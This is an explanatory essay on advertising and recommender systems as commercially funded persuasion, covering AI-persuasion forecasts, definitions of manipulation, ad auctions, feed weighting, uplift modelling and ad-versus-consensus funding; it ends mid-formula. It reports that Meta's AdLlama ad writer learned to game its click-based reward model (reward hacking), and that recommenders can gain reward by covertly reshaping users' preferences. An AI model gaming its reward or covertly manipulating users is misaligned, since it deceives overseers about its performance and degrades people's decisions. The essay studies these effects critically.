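# Advertising and Recommender Systems as Commercially Funded Persuasion

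## What is the claim, and what would count as superhuman influence?

Advertising pays for most free search engines, social networks and video sites. Their operators earn money when users see ads, click on them and buy things, and have built machine-learning systems to make this happen more often. Ad systems pick which ad to show a user at a given moment, and recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos or products each user sees. Both learn from records of what earlier users did, and engineers tune both to increase measured activity such as clicks, viewing time and purchases.

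Suppose a woman is looking for running shoes on her phone. While the page loads, a model scores the candidate ads using patterns from billions of past responses and puts the one with the best expected return at the top. The system records her response, even if she ignores the ad. The same evening, her town council holds a public meeting on whether to close a street to cars. Thirty people come, four do most of the talking, and the councillors learn little about what the town would accept. Nobody has a log of ten million earlier meetings about streets to learn from, and no company loses revenue if this one goes badly.

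The contrast suggests the claim that businesses paid for machines that influence people better than humans can, and did so before anyone had built comparably good machines for helping people agree.

### Where the worry came from

The early statements of this worry were forecasts about future AI. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) pointed out that campaigns and advertisers already tested their messages on audiences and that ranked feeds already decided much of what people read. It predicted that language models would add conversation, and that a system with logs of millions of conversations could refine tactics that no human persuader gets to try often enough to perfect. Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, thought that progress would probably be slow, that defences would improve as well, and that society would get somewhat worse at working out what is true, but did not expect a catastrophe.

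A year later, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) argued that machine learning might be especially well suited to persuasion because the task is short and feedback is plentiful. With $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a model and report their opinions afterwards, which would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Barnes named digital advertising as a likely source of demand, but doubted that a large industry reliably produces good research. Her example was the protein-structure system AlphaFold, which was built by DeepMind, an AI company, although the pharmaceutical industry had far more money at stake. She also thought the effects of existing social media persuasion were "probably overblown".

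Barnes set a demanding bar for "highly competent persuasion". A person who has been warned that an AI may lie to them, and who talks to it for as long as they like, must have an even chance of trusting it more than their other sources for the next few days. She gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up".

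The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who posted on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it overtook people in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. OpenAI included persuasion among the tracked risks in its first framework for dangerous capabilities. It later removed persuasion from that list and wrote that it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that change in April 2025.

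By that October, Altman was worried about less deliberate persuasion. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he described a single model that the whole world talks to and that "subtly convinces you of something" without anybody intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

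The claim that advertising has already produced a superhuman persuader goes further than the earlier claims it grew out of. Kokotajlo, Barnes and Altman did not assert it, and Barnes's essay contains two of the better reasons to doubt it.

### Four assertions in one

Taken apart, the claim says that:

1. commerce pays for influence, on a scale that nobody matches for agreement;
2. the resulting capability exceeds that of people;
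3. it arrived before comparable tools for consensus-building;
4. the order of arrival matters.

Each of these could be false on its own. Financial records can settle most of the question about money, and nobody doubts that the sums are large (Barnes put digital advertising at roughly $400 billion for 2020). But an industry can spend heavily on a weak product, so budgets alone don't prove capability. The word "resulting" also implies that advertising produced the capability. If the most persuasive machines turn out to be chatbots trained on general text, superhuman influence may exist, but advertising may have had little to do with it.

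To show that influence came before tools for agreement, we would have to date both using the same measure, but a shift in opinion and a settled dispute have no common unit. The fairest substitute is probably to compare each machine with a skilled person doing the same job: an AI persuader with a professional canvasser, and an AI mediator with a human one. The hardest part to test is whether the order matters, because we would need to know what would have happened if the tools for agreement had come first. Someone could accept everything else and still deny that the order matters, arguing that the same language models can serve both purposes and that the effects of a gap of a few years will fade.

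### Persuasion, manipulation and consensus-building

Persuasion, broadly defined, is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. They define manipulative AI output as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's own scrutiny. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who uses both in one conversation by citing good research on the benefits of exercise and also remarking on the client's waistline.

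Manipulation is influence that works by being hidden or by bypassing a person's judgment. This definition is too loose to apply to a ranking algorithm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) surveys existing definitions and finds that they draw on four features.

The first is incentive, which a system has if influencing people would raise the reward it receives in training. Suppose engineers train a recommender to maximize a user's clicks over many months. Its recommendations today affect the user's tastes, and those tastes affect how easily it gets clicks later. Making the user more predictable can therefore raise its reward, though the system may never learn to do this if it has too little data or training.

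Intent separates systems that reliably act on the incentive from those that influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards an objective, and they say this is not a claim about machine minds. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adjusts to keep its influence.

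Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when a person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion when the person knows about it but does not assent.

Harm is the most contested of the four, because it requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. For a social media feed, the alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all, and the answer depends on which one is used. Some apparent manipulation also does good. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people do not bother to opt out.

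The shoe ad meets these four criteria to different degrees. The incentive is clear, because the advertiser pays for purchases. The ad is partly covert, because the shopper can see from the "sponsored" label that somebody paid, but not why she is seeing this shoe now. Intent is doubtful in a model that scores one ad at a time, and there may be no harm, because she needed shoes. Carroll and colleagues do not say how many criteria a case must meet, and they think there is no consensus definition of manipulation. None of the criteria measures the strength of influence, which can be slight when a system manipulates people and large when it uses honest argument.

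Consensus-building means finding or creating positions that people who disagree can each endorse. A persuader seeks a particular outcome, such as a purchase or a vote, whereas the mediator in the street dispute starts with no preferred plan. The mediator succeeds if the shopkeepers and the cyclists both accept a plan, perhaps one that neither had in mind at the outset. Success therefore depends on approval from every side, not on movement towards a sponsor's view. Persuasion and consensus-building can overlap, because participants in a mediation persuade one another, and a dishonest mediator could manufacture agreement by hiding a proposal's drawbacks.

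### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Machines passed people in reach and speed long ago. No salesperson can choose an opening line for each of a billion customers in the time a page takes to load. But the printing press also reached more people than any orator could, so if reach were enough to count as superhuman influence, the claim about capability would be true but not very interesting.

Predicting who will respond is a different skill. A model that has seen billions of responses can very plausibly do this better than a marketing department, but that doesn't show that it changes what anyone does. Suppose the model finds a group in which 10% of the people who see an ad for shoes buy them. The advertiser counts each purchase as a conversion. If 9.9% of the group would have bought the shoes anyway, the ad caused one sale for every thousand people who saw it. That difference is the incremental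 effect, or lift, and measuring it requires a comparison with similar people who did not see the ad.

Conversational AI also gains little persuasive power from knowing about the person it is talking to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested this by giving models information about the people they were trying to persuade. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than one point, while a prompt that focused on supplying information moved opinion by 10.6 points in total. The marketing researcher Jake Teeny told Kellogg Insight (2026) that, for now, AI is more useful for targeting ads than for personalizing messages.

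Most people take "superhuman persuasion" to mean persuasive force, or how far one encounter moves the person reached. Even in this sense, the threshold for "superhuman" has varied widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* reserved the phrase "superhuman persuasive threat" for a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, set a much lower threshold. Human raters scored replies to posts from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and "clear superhuman performance" meant scoring well above the 95th percentile of human replies. Models at the time reached the 80th to 90th percentile. The test also relied on onlookers' ratings, which are weaker evidence of persuasion than a changed mind.

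A more useful standard, between these, is whether the machine shifts attitudes or choices further than skilled, motivated people do with the same audience and in the same medium. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI now meets this standard in written conversation, though its lead over coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human speed and message length. Speed can therefore add to persuasive force, so the three meanings of "superhuman" are less independent than they look. The date when influence became superhuman still differs greatly between them, and anyone arguing about what came first has to specify which meaning they are using.

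### Small effects on very large audiences

Weak persuasion can matter more than strong persuasion if it reaches enough people. As a rough rule,

people moved = people targeted × share who have the encounter × change per encounter.

A message that reached a billion people and changed the choice of one in ten thousand (0.01 percentage points) would affect 100,000 people. A conversation that shifted support for a policy by 21 percentage points would affect 210 people if it were held with a thousand. The mass message would match that total even if it changed the choice of only about one person in 4.8 million.

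The 21-point shift came from one openly persuasive chat about a universal basic income, in an experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The same experiment shows why nobody should multiply that figure by a billion. Other participants spent eight weeks with an assistant instructed to slip in arguments against their view when the subject came up naturally, and their support moved by about 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. The subject never came up for 40% of them, but that explains only part of the gap, because the shift is still under 2 points if it all came from the other 60%. The rest is because a passing remark persuades people much less than an argument does.

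Facebook's voting reminders show how a small effect per person can add up across a large audience. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, the company showed most of its adult American users a banner, stories about friends who had voted, or both. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million of these users to public voting records and found that the banner and stories together raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points. They estimate that the messages brought out about 90,000 extra voters directly, and another 180,000 among recipients' close friends.

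The reminder pushed everyone towards voting, but most advertising pushes people in competing directions. If one shoe company slightly shifts a million buyers and its rival shifts them back, multiplying the effect per person by the number of buyers gives a large total for each company, but the net effect is near zero. A large net effect requires a sponsor without an equal opponent, or a platform that pushes all its users in one direction.

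Effects this small are also very hard to detect. Even with 15 million records, the uncertainty range for the turnout effect was 0.03 to 0.44 points, mainly because Facebook had withheld both messages from only about 150,000 of the matched users. An experimenter would need roughly 200 million people in each group just to put the hundredth-of-a-point effect in the example above two standard errors from zero, assuming a yes-or-no choice that divides people evenly. Only the largest platforms have audiences of that size, and Carroll and colleagues note that outside researchers can seldom access the platforms' systems.

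## How do ad and recommender systems learn to influence behaviour?

The companies that run these systems publish a fair amount about how they work, mostly in engineering papers and blog posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X, formerly Twitter, released code for its main feed on 20 January 2026. Systems that select ads, videos or posts share much of their design, and they all learn by repeating the same loop.

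### One turn of the loop

The loop begins with the platform's log of what each user sees, clicks, watches and scrolls past. The event that matters most to an advertiser often happens on the shop's own website, and the platform learns of it through a tracking pixel, a small piece of code that the shop puts on its pages (early versions loaded an invisible image one pixel wide, hence the name). When the woman looking for running shoes reaches the page that confirms her order, her browser runs the code and sends the platform a record of the purchase, often with the price and an identifier such as a cookie or a scrambled email address. If the platform can match the identifier to her account, it can link the sale to an ad it showed her two days earlier. It then has a training example made up of a person, an ad and a result.

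When a user opens YouTube, the catalogue contains billions of videos, too many for an elaborate model to score while the user waits, so a model that needs less computation first draws up a shortlist. X (2026) describes a common way to do this. One neural network turns the user's recent activity into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. It adds recent posts from accounts the user follows, then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.

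A larger model predicts how the user would respond to each item on the shortlist. For ads, it usually predicts whether the user will click, and *ML-DCN* (2026), a paper on Pinterest's ad system, defines the click-through rate as the probability of a click once the ad has appeared. X's model predicts fifteen different actions for every post. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and X says it has replaced every input that engineers used to design by hand. The model receives the sequence of posts that the user liked, replied to and shared. If people who watch marathon videos in March tend to buy shoes in April, a model of this kind can learn that pattern from the log without anyone writing a rule for it.

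The system then combines the predictions into a score for each item, shows the items that score highest and records what happens. Each outcome becomes a new training example. Meta retrains its largest ad model continuously (Meta, 2025). *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube model that trains on roughly 250 million examples every day.

This log contains no responses to the ads that lost, but engineers can get them by occasionally showing items that the model ranks lower. It also doesn't show what the woman would have done if she had seen no ad, and more clicks won't reveal that.

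### Turning predictions into an order

Ads compete in an auction. Advertisers choose a goal, a budget and a bidding strategy, as Meta's *Bidding* sets out, and the platform runs an auction each time it has a space to fill. The highest bid does not necessarily win. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the rule for Facebook as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality.

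Jon Loomer, who trains people to advertise on Meta's platforms, lists the same factors. Google says in *About the Display Network ad auction* that it ranks ads on other companies' websites by bids, campaign goals and a quality score. *CTR Prediction on Alibaba's Taobao Advertising Dataset* (2025) explains that when advertisers pay by the click, the order of ads usually depends on the bid times the predicted click-through rate.

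Suppose one shoe company bids $20 for a purchase, and the model estimates a 0.4% chance that the woman will buy. The ad is worth $20 × 0.004 = $0.08 each time it appears. A second company bids $5, but the model estimates a 2% chance that she will buy its shoes, so its ad is worth $5 × 0.02 = $0.10. If the two ads have equal quality scores, the second ad wins even though its bid is a quarter of the first.

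The losing company would win if it bid more than $25, if it improved its quality score by more than two cents' worth, or if the model put the chance of a purchase above 0.5%. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in one prediction can therefore change which ad she sees, which helps explain why the platforms work so hard on small gains in accuracy. The platforms may also bear the cost of bad predictions. An advertiser that chooses to pay Google per conversion owes nothing if its ad is shown a thousand times without a sale.

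A feed has no bids, so the operator decides what each response is worth. X multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action).

X scores posts by giving positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that no one author fills the screen.

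The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In 2023 Twitter published an earlier version of its formula. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports a reading of it by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. By his reading, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much.

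Under those weights, a holiday photo that a user has a 10% chance of liking, a 1% chance of retweeting and a 0.1% chance of replying to scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.087, measured in retweets. An irritating opinion with chances of 2%, 0.5% and 1% scores 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.27 = 0.285. The opinion scores more than three times as high, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. This could happen even if the model predicted all six probabilities perfectly, because people at the company decided how heavily to weight replies.

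It also matters which actions a feed predicts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* welcomed the apparent absence of predictions about dwelling (pausing on a post while scrolling), because people pause on trash they would never choose to share. X's 2026 list of predicted actions includes dwelling. However, published code is a limited guide to what a feed favours, because the formula depends mostly on a model with learned parameters. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says that releasing part of the code is unlikely to bring much clarity.

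### Trying every change on users

Engineers also change the system itself and test the changes on users. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns some users or page requests to a new version and the rest to the old one, then compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the change.

*Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) reports a typical test. Douyin is TikTok's Chinese sister app, and ByteDance owns both. For seven days, Douyin's engineers gave each test group 5% of the traffic and added a new way of finding candidate ads, changing nothing else. The platform's two measures of ad revenue rose by 0.56% and 0.66%.

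Gains of this size add up. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes how engineers at Kuaishou, another Chinese video app, made eight changes to an ad system one after another and measured the total gain after each. Revenue was 0.58% higher than under the old system after the first change, 2% higher after five, and 3.07% higher after all eight. If a company made fifty changes in a year and each really added 0.4%, revenue would end up 22% higher. The actual total would probably be lower, because companies tend to keep changes that did well in tests partly by luck.

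The tests form a second, slower loop around the first. Engineers can keep whatever raises the number they care about without knowing why people respond to it. If that number reflects activity over months, the process may even favour systems that change what people want. The tests also measure how the company's own choices affect behaviour, which the prediction model does not.

The measured effect of a recommender system depends heavily on which behaviour the company counts. He et al. added their new model's suggestions to YouTube's candidate pool and, for a fair comparison, gave the best existing model the same number of extra places. On Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos, the click-through rate on the recommendation panel rose by 4.96%, but views rose by only 0.39% and the number of engaged users by 0.28%. Many of the additional clicks probably replaced viewing that would have happened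 anyway.

### Predicting a purchase and causing one

The auction has the same weakness, and there it can cost advertisers a lot of money. Its action rate includes purchases that would have happened anyway, as in the group of shoe buyers described earlier, of whom 10% buy with the ad and 9.9% without it. In a second group, 2% buy with the ad and 1% without it. An advertiser who bids $5 a purchase gets these results from a thousand people in each group:

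| | Likely buyers | Persuadable buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one showing in the auction | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Purchases after the ad | 100 | 20 |
| Purchases the ad caused | 1 | 10 |
| Cost at $5 a purchase | $500 | $100 |
| Cost of each extra sale | $500 | $10 |

A perfectly accurate prediction model would score the first group five times as high, and the advertiser would pay fifty times as much for each sale the ad caused.

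Uplift modelling tries to target the second group. Instead of the chance of a purchase, it estimates the difference that the ad makes for a person with characteristics x:

uplift(x) = P(purchase | ad, x) − P(purchase | no ad, x).

The simplest method starts with an experiment in which the advertiser or platform randomly withholds the ad from some people. Analysts train one model to predict purchases using data from people who could see the ad, and another using data from people who could not. For each person, they subtract the second prediction from the first, then aim the ad at people for whom the difference is large. Practitioners often sort customers into four types: people who buy only if they see the ad, people who buy either way, people who never buy, and people whom the ad puts off. Aiming the ad at everyone who is likely to buy would reach the second type as well as the first.

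Uplift is much harder to learn than purchasing. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad, so no single record shows the ad's effect, and that effect is usually small compared with the noise. Data on about 3,600 people would be enough to estimate a 10% purchase rate to within about a percentage point. An experimenter would need about 720,000 people in each group, one shown the ad and one not, to distinguish an uplift of 0.1 percentage points from zero by two standard errors. A model that tries to find which kinds of people have the larger uplift needs even more data. The experiment also costs money, because the platform has to leave ad space unsold or give it to somebody else.

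The platform's incentive to bear that cost is mixed. If it charges advertisers $5 per conversion, it earns $5 whether the ad persuaded the buyer or she had already decided to buy. Advertisers can run their own experiments to find out how many sales the ads caused and move their budgets accordingly, so a platform can't ignore the difference forever. But when a company announces a 3% rise in ad conversions, even after a well-run A/B test, some of the rise may come from a better predictor showing ads to people who would have bought anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much ads add to total sales.

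### An ad writer that learns from clicks

The system described so far chooses among existing ads. AdLlama, a language model from Meta, helps write the ads. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all of whom work or used to work at Meta, describe how they built and tested it.

Researchers were using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, to write better-performing ads before the current language models existed, and *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes its use as widespread. AdLlama's makers brought the method to a product that tens of thousands of businesses could use, and they tested the model there.

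The product suggests rewordings of an ad. If a bookshop owner types a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, it offers several alternatives that the owner can accept, edit or ignore. One ad can run with up to five versions of its text, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that do best. The product launched in November 2023 with a version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. This version was trained to imitate rewrites by a larger language model that followed instructions such as "make clear" or "empathize". A second version was also trained on rewrites by human contractors. Neither version was trained on data about which ads people clicked.

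To supply that information, Jiang and colleagues needed a reward model, a program that scores a piece of text. They used records from an older Meta tool that had let advertisers test several texts of their own with the same picture and target audience. These records let the team compare wording alone, whereas click-through rates for different ads also depend on the type of business, such as a restaurant or an estate agent. The team made about 7 million pairs that differed only in the main text, using English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had appeared at least 2,000 times. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the better one.

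The reward model learned to give each text y a score r(y) such that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

Two texts with equal scores have equal chances, and the gap between their chances grows with the gap between their scores. The team also trained a model to predict click-through rates directly, but it was worse at telling similar texts apart.

Even the better version picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the errors must come from random variation in the click data. A text with a true click-through rate of 3% will get about 60 clicks from 2,000 showings, give or take eight, so many close pairs have a winner only by chance. Still, the result suggests that wording alone only weakly predicts which of two ads people will click.

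The team then had the language model write ads, scored them with the reward model, and trained the language model to score higher. They subtracted a penalty from the score if the model drifted too far from its starting version, and another for length, because the ads tended to get longer. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The language model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues checked for this with a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments. They chose a version of the language model from before the ads got worse.

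The field test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, and covered 34,849 US advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad versions. Advertisers were randomly assigned a tool that used either AdLlama or the second imitation model. The outcome was each advertiser's click-through rate in Facebook's mobile feed. It included all ads the advertiser created during the test that were designed to get an immediate response, even those that didn't use the tool's suggestions.

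Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with the imitation model. That is a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks for every thousand showings. The evidence for an increase looks solid, but its size is much less certain. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.7% to 13%, and a simple comparison of all clicks and showings in each group, without adjusting for the advertisers' past results, gave a gain of 13%, from 3.04% to 3.44%.

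Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, about 20 per advertiser instead of 17, though they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, but the extra versions also gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could have raised the click-through rate even without better wording. The comparison was with an imitation model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better ads than a good copywriter.

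Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama with clicks as the reward. They call clicks a proxy for purchases, which they considered too rare and noisy to train on. The reward did not depend on what readers came to believe about the product. They trained the model in a single round on old records, without feeding back the results of its own ads. The study shows that a platform can use its records of past behaviour to make a language model write ads that people click more often. It offers no evidence that AdLlama can change a person's mind, and the gain is modest for a model trained on 7 million comparisons.

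### The models in use in 2026

The largest ad and feed models have borrowed much from language models, including transformers, specialized chips and the practice of scaling up. Meta's central ad model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), learns from people's responses to ads and their ordinary activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of "sparse" parameters and billions of "dense" ones, and trains on several thousand graphics chips with four times the computation of a year earlier. The sparse parameters are mostly lookup tables, with a row of numbers for each user, ad or other item. Each prediction uses only a few rows, so a trillion sparse parameters involve far less computation than a trillion parameters in a language model.

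Meta mostly uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller models that serve users, partly by having them imitate GEM's predictions. It credited GEM with increasing ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025.

Time is the main constraint when a system ranks ads. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes splitting the work between two models to reduce the delay. A large model processes thousands of a user's past actions in advance, without reference to any particular ad, and stores a summary. When the user opens the app, a faster model combines the summary with the user's latest activity and the candidate ads. Histories that mixed views, clicks and purchases produced better predictions than histories of one kind of action.

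The other approach puts a very large model into the live system and does the heavy computation on a user's history once per request rather than once per ad. Meta launched such a model on Instagram in late 2025 (Meta, 2026). It has around a trillion parameters and responds in about a tenth of a second. It raised conversions by 3% and click-through by 5% among the users it targeted. Meta's announcements overlap, so these percentages cannot be added together.

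Google's published example is PLUM, which He and colleagues built from Gemini, the company's language model, to find videos that YouTube might recommend. They first gave every video a short code that reflects its content and which other videos people watch alongside it. Then they trained the model further on both watch histories and video descriptions, so that it could handle the codes together with ordinary words. Finally, they trained it to produce the code of the video that a user clicked next, giving more weight to clicks that earned a higher reward under a formula the engineers wrote. The live version uses about 900 million parameters at a time.

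He and colleagues also tested how much starting from a language model, Gemini, helped, by measuring how often the video a user watched next was among the recommender's first ten suggestions. Without the middle stage, a model that started from scratch managed 19% and one that started from Gemini managed 23%. With the middle stage, the figures were 27% and 28%. Most of the improvement came from records of what people watch, and general knowledge of language added one point for models already trained on those records.

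The best available evidence for TikTok comes from Douyin. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling ByteDance's ranking model from about 1 billion parameters to 7 billion in live tests on Douyin's ads, and to 15 billion in tests on stored data. In other parts of ByteDance's business, the new design raised shopping orders by 1.66% and live-streaming revenue by 1.4%. Kuaishou has gone further towards reinforcement learning. Its ad recommender generates a list of ads and is rewarded based on their business value. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that this recommender brought in up to 4.2% more ad revenue than the system it replaced.

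Bigger models keep helping, but each further gain takes more computation than the last. Meta found that the accuracy of its ad predictions improves with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling of computation brings about the same gain, and it sees no sign of this trend levelling off. In *SepLRM*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn that costs at ByteDance grow at least roughly in proportion to computation while the gains shrink, so at some point a larger model stops being worth the money. Some computation was wasted because many separate models each processed the same users' histories. They instead use one shared model that processes the histories once and lets the other models look up what they need. In shopping, this raised the value of goods sold by between 0.35% and 4.81%, and the return on investment was 2.6 times that of comparable separate models.

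## Who pays for influence, and who pays for agreement?

An expensive new model that raises ad revenue by 1% pays for itself only if the revenue is very large. Meta earned $63.06 billion from ads in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), so another 1% would have added about $630 million. Nobody earns a comparable amount by improving a town meeting by 1%.

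### More than a trillion dollars a year

Forecasters define the ad market differently, but they all expect advertisers to spend more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. The research company WARC expects $1.34 trillion, a rise of 11.9%, according to Rijo's *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* (2026). WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) predicted 8.9% growth, to $1.3 trillion, excluding US political ads. WPP Media has since raised its growth forecast to 11%, according to Business Quarter's *Global advertising growth forecast rises to 11%* (2026). EMARKETER's *Worldwide Ad Spending H1 2026* (2026) gives the lowest of the recent estimates, $1.17 trillion.

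By WARC's count, social media, search and retail media (ads that shops such as Amazon sell on their own sites) receive about two-thirds of advertising spending, or $892 billion. Software usually decides who sees which ad in these channels. Television receives $176 billion, which WARC expects to shrink in 2027.

WARC expects Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to take $659.6 billion in 2026, or 59.7% of all ad spending outside China. Google Search and related services brought Alphabet $63.35 billion in the third quarter, almost the same amount as Meta made from ads (EconoTimes, *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet's Google Search & Other at 26%*, 2026). YouTube ads brought Alphabet another $11.2 billion (Cobb, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026).

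### What the money buys

Most of this money pays for space and attention. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, quotes Alphabet's definition of cost per click as the average amount it charges advertisers "for each engagement by users". In the third quarter, Google's paid clicks rose 8% and its cost per click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue from search and related services. At Meta, the number of ads shown rose 10% and the average price rose 14%, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in ad revenue.

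Neither calculation includes the number of people who changed their minds. The price gives some indication of that number, because advertisers bid more when they believe ads bring in sales. But they also bid more when a rival enters the auction or profit margins rise, and their beliefs can be wrong. An advertiser who pays per purchase also pays for purchases that would have happened anyway.

Research spending would be a better guide to how hard companies are trying to build machines that influence people. Meta (2026) reported research and development costs of $57.37 billion for 2025, against ad revenue of $196.18 billion. Of every $100 the company took in that year, about $29 went on research and development, $18 on running its services and $12 on marketing and administration, leaving $41 in operating profit.

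Even the research figure is too broad, because it covers virtual-reality headsets, language models and ordinary software engineering as well as the systems that rank ads and posts. Meta's headset division cost about $21.4 billion to run in 2025. Even if all of that was research, Meta spent at least $36 billion on other research. It doesn't publish how much of that went on advertising.

The trend in Meta's research and development spending is also hard to interpret. The company spent $39.35 billion in the first half of 2026, 57% more than a year earlier, while its ad revenue grew by 30%. Much of the extra spending probably went toward competing with other laboratories to build general AI models.

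The same problem affects capital spending, which goes mostly to data centres and their equipment. Meta spent $34.91 billion in the third quarter, compared with $19.4 billion a year earlier according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion. EconoTimes notes that neither company reported how much of this went to AI, let alone to AI for ads. Alphabet also rents computing power to other businesses, and its cloud revenue doubled over the year.

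The cost of research into commercial influence is unknown. At Meta alone, it could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to half of the research budget, or roughly $6 billion to $29 billion a year.

### Budgets for agreement

The best-known software for finding agreement in large groups is Polis, which collects short statements from participants and maps where their votes on them coincide. The Computational Democracy Project, a non-profit founded in 2018, maintains it. According to tax-filing data on Siviq, the organization spent about $232,600 on professional services, nearly a quarter of it on fundraising. Meta spent about as much on research and development every two minutes in 2025, although professional services are only one part of the non-profit's budget.

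Volunteers fill some of the gap. They gave Polis more than 125 hours of advanced coding in 2022, or about three weeks of one programmer's time, according to Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits. The non-profit also reconciles versions of the code made by other contributors, including several national governments.

AI laboratories have paid for some work on democratic input. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. The laboratories fund their own research on mediation, such as Google DeepMind's, from general research budgets. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment to spend over several years. It studies cooperation among AI systems as well as among people, so only part of that money supports work on consensus-building.

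Governments pay more, but mainly to hold meetings. France spent more than €5 million on its Citizens' Convention for Climate, which brought 150 randomly chosen people together over several months in 2019 and 2020. Most of the cost of such an assembly is travel, accommodation, staff and payments to participants. Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK, which had a budget of £520,000. Two charitable foundations provided £400,000 of it.

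No agency or trade body adds these budgets together, so there is no total to compare with the advertising figures, but a generous guess can show the order of magnitude. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has counted more than 700 citizens' assemblies and similar processes since 1979. If 700 of them had each cost €5 million, far more than most did, the total for more than four decades would be €3.5 billion, about what Meta earns from ads in six days.

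Even if the world spent $100 million a year on AI software for consensus-building, well above the total of known budgets, one tenth of Meta's 2025 research costs would still be 57 times as much. So the claim that commerce spends far more on influence than anyone spends on agreement holds despite considerable uncertainty about both figures.

However, the gap in capability is probably smaller than the gap in funding. A small team building an AI mediator can start from a general language model that someone else spent billions training. An ad-ranking model is much less useful to that team because it was trained on ad clicks.

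Societies also spend a great deal on agreement in a much broader sense. Legislators, diplomats, family lawyers and trade-union negotiators all devote much of their working lives to it. But most of this money pays for people's time, and very little goes into machines that improve with each case.

### Why the town meeting has no sponsor

Economists have a standard explanation for underfunding of this kind. Suppose a plan for the disputed street is worth b dollars to each of n residents, and finding it costs c dollars. The search is worthwhile for the town if

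n × b > c,

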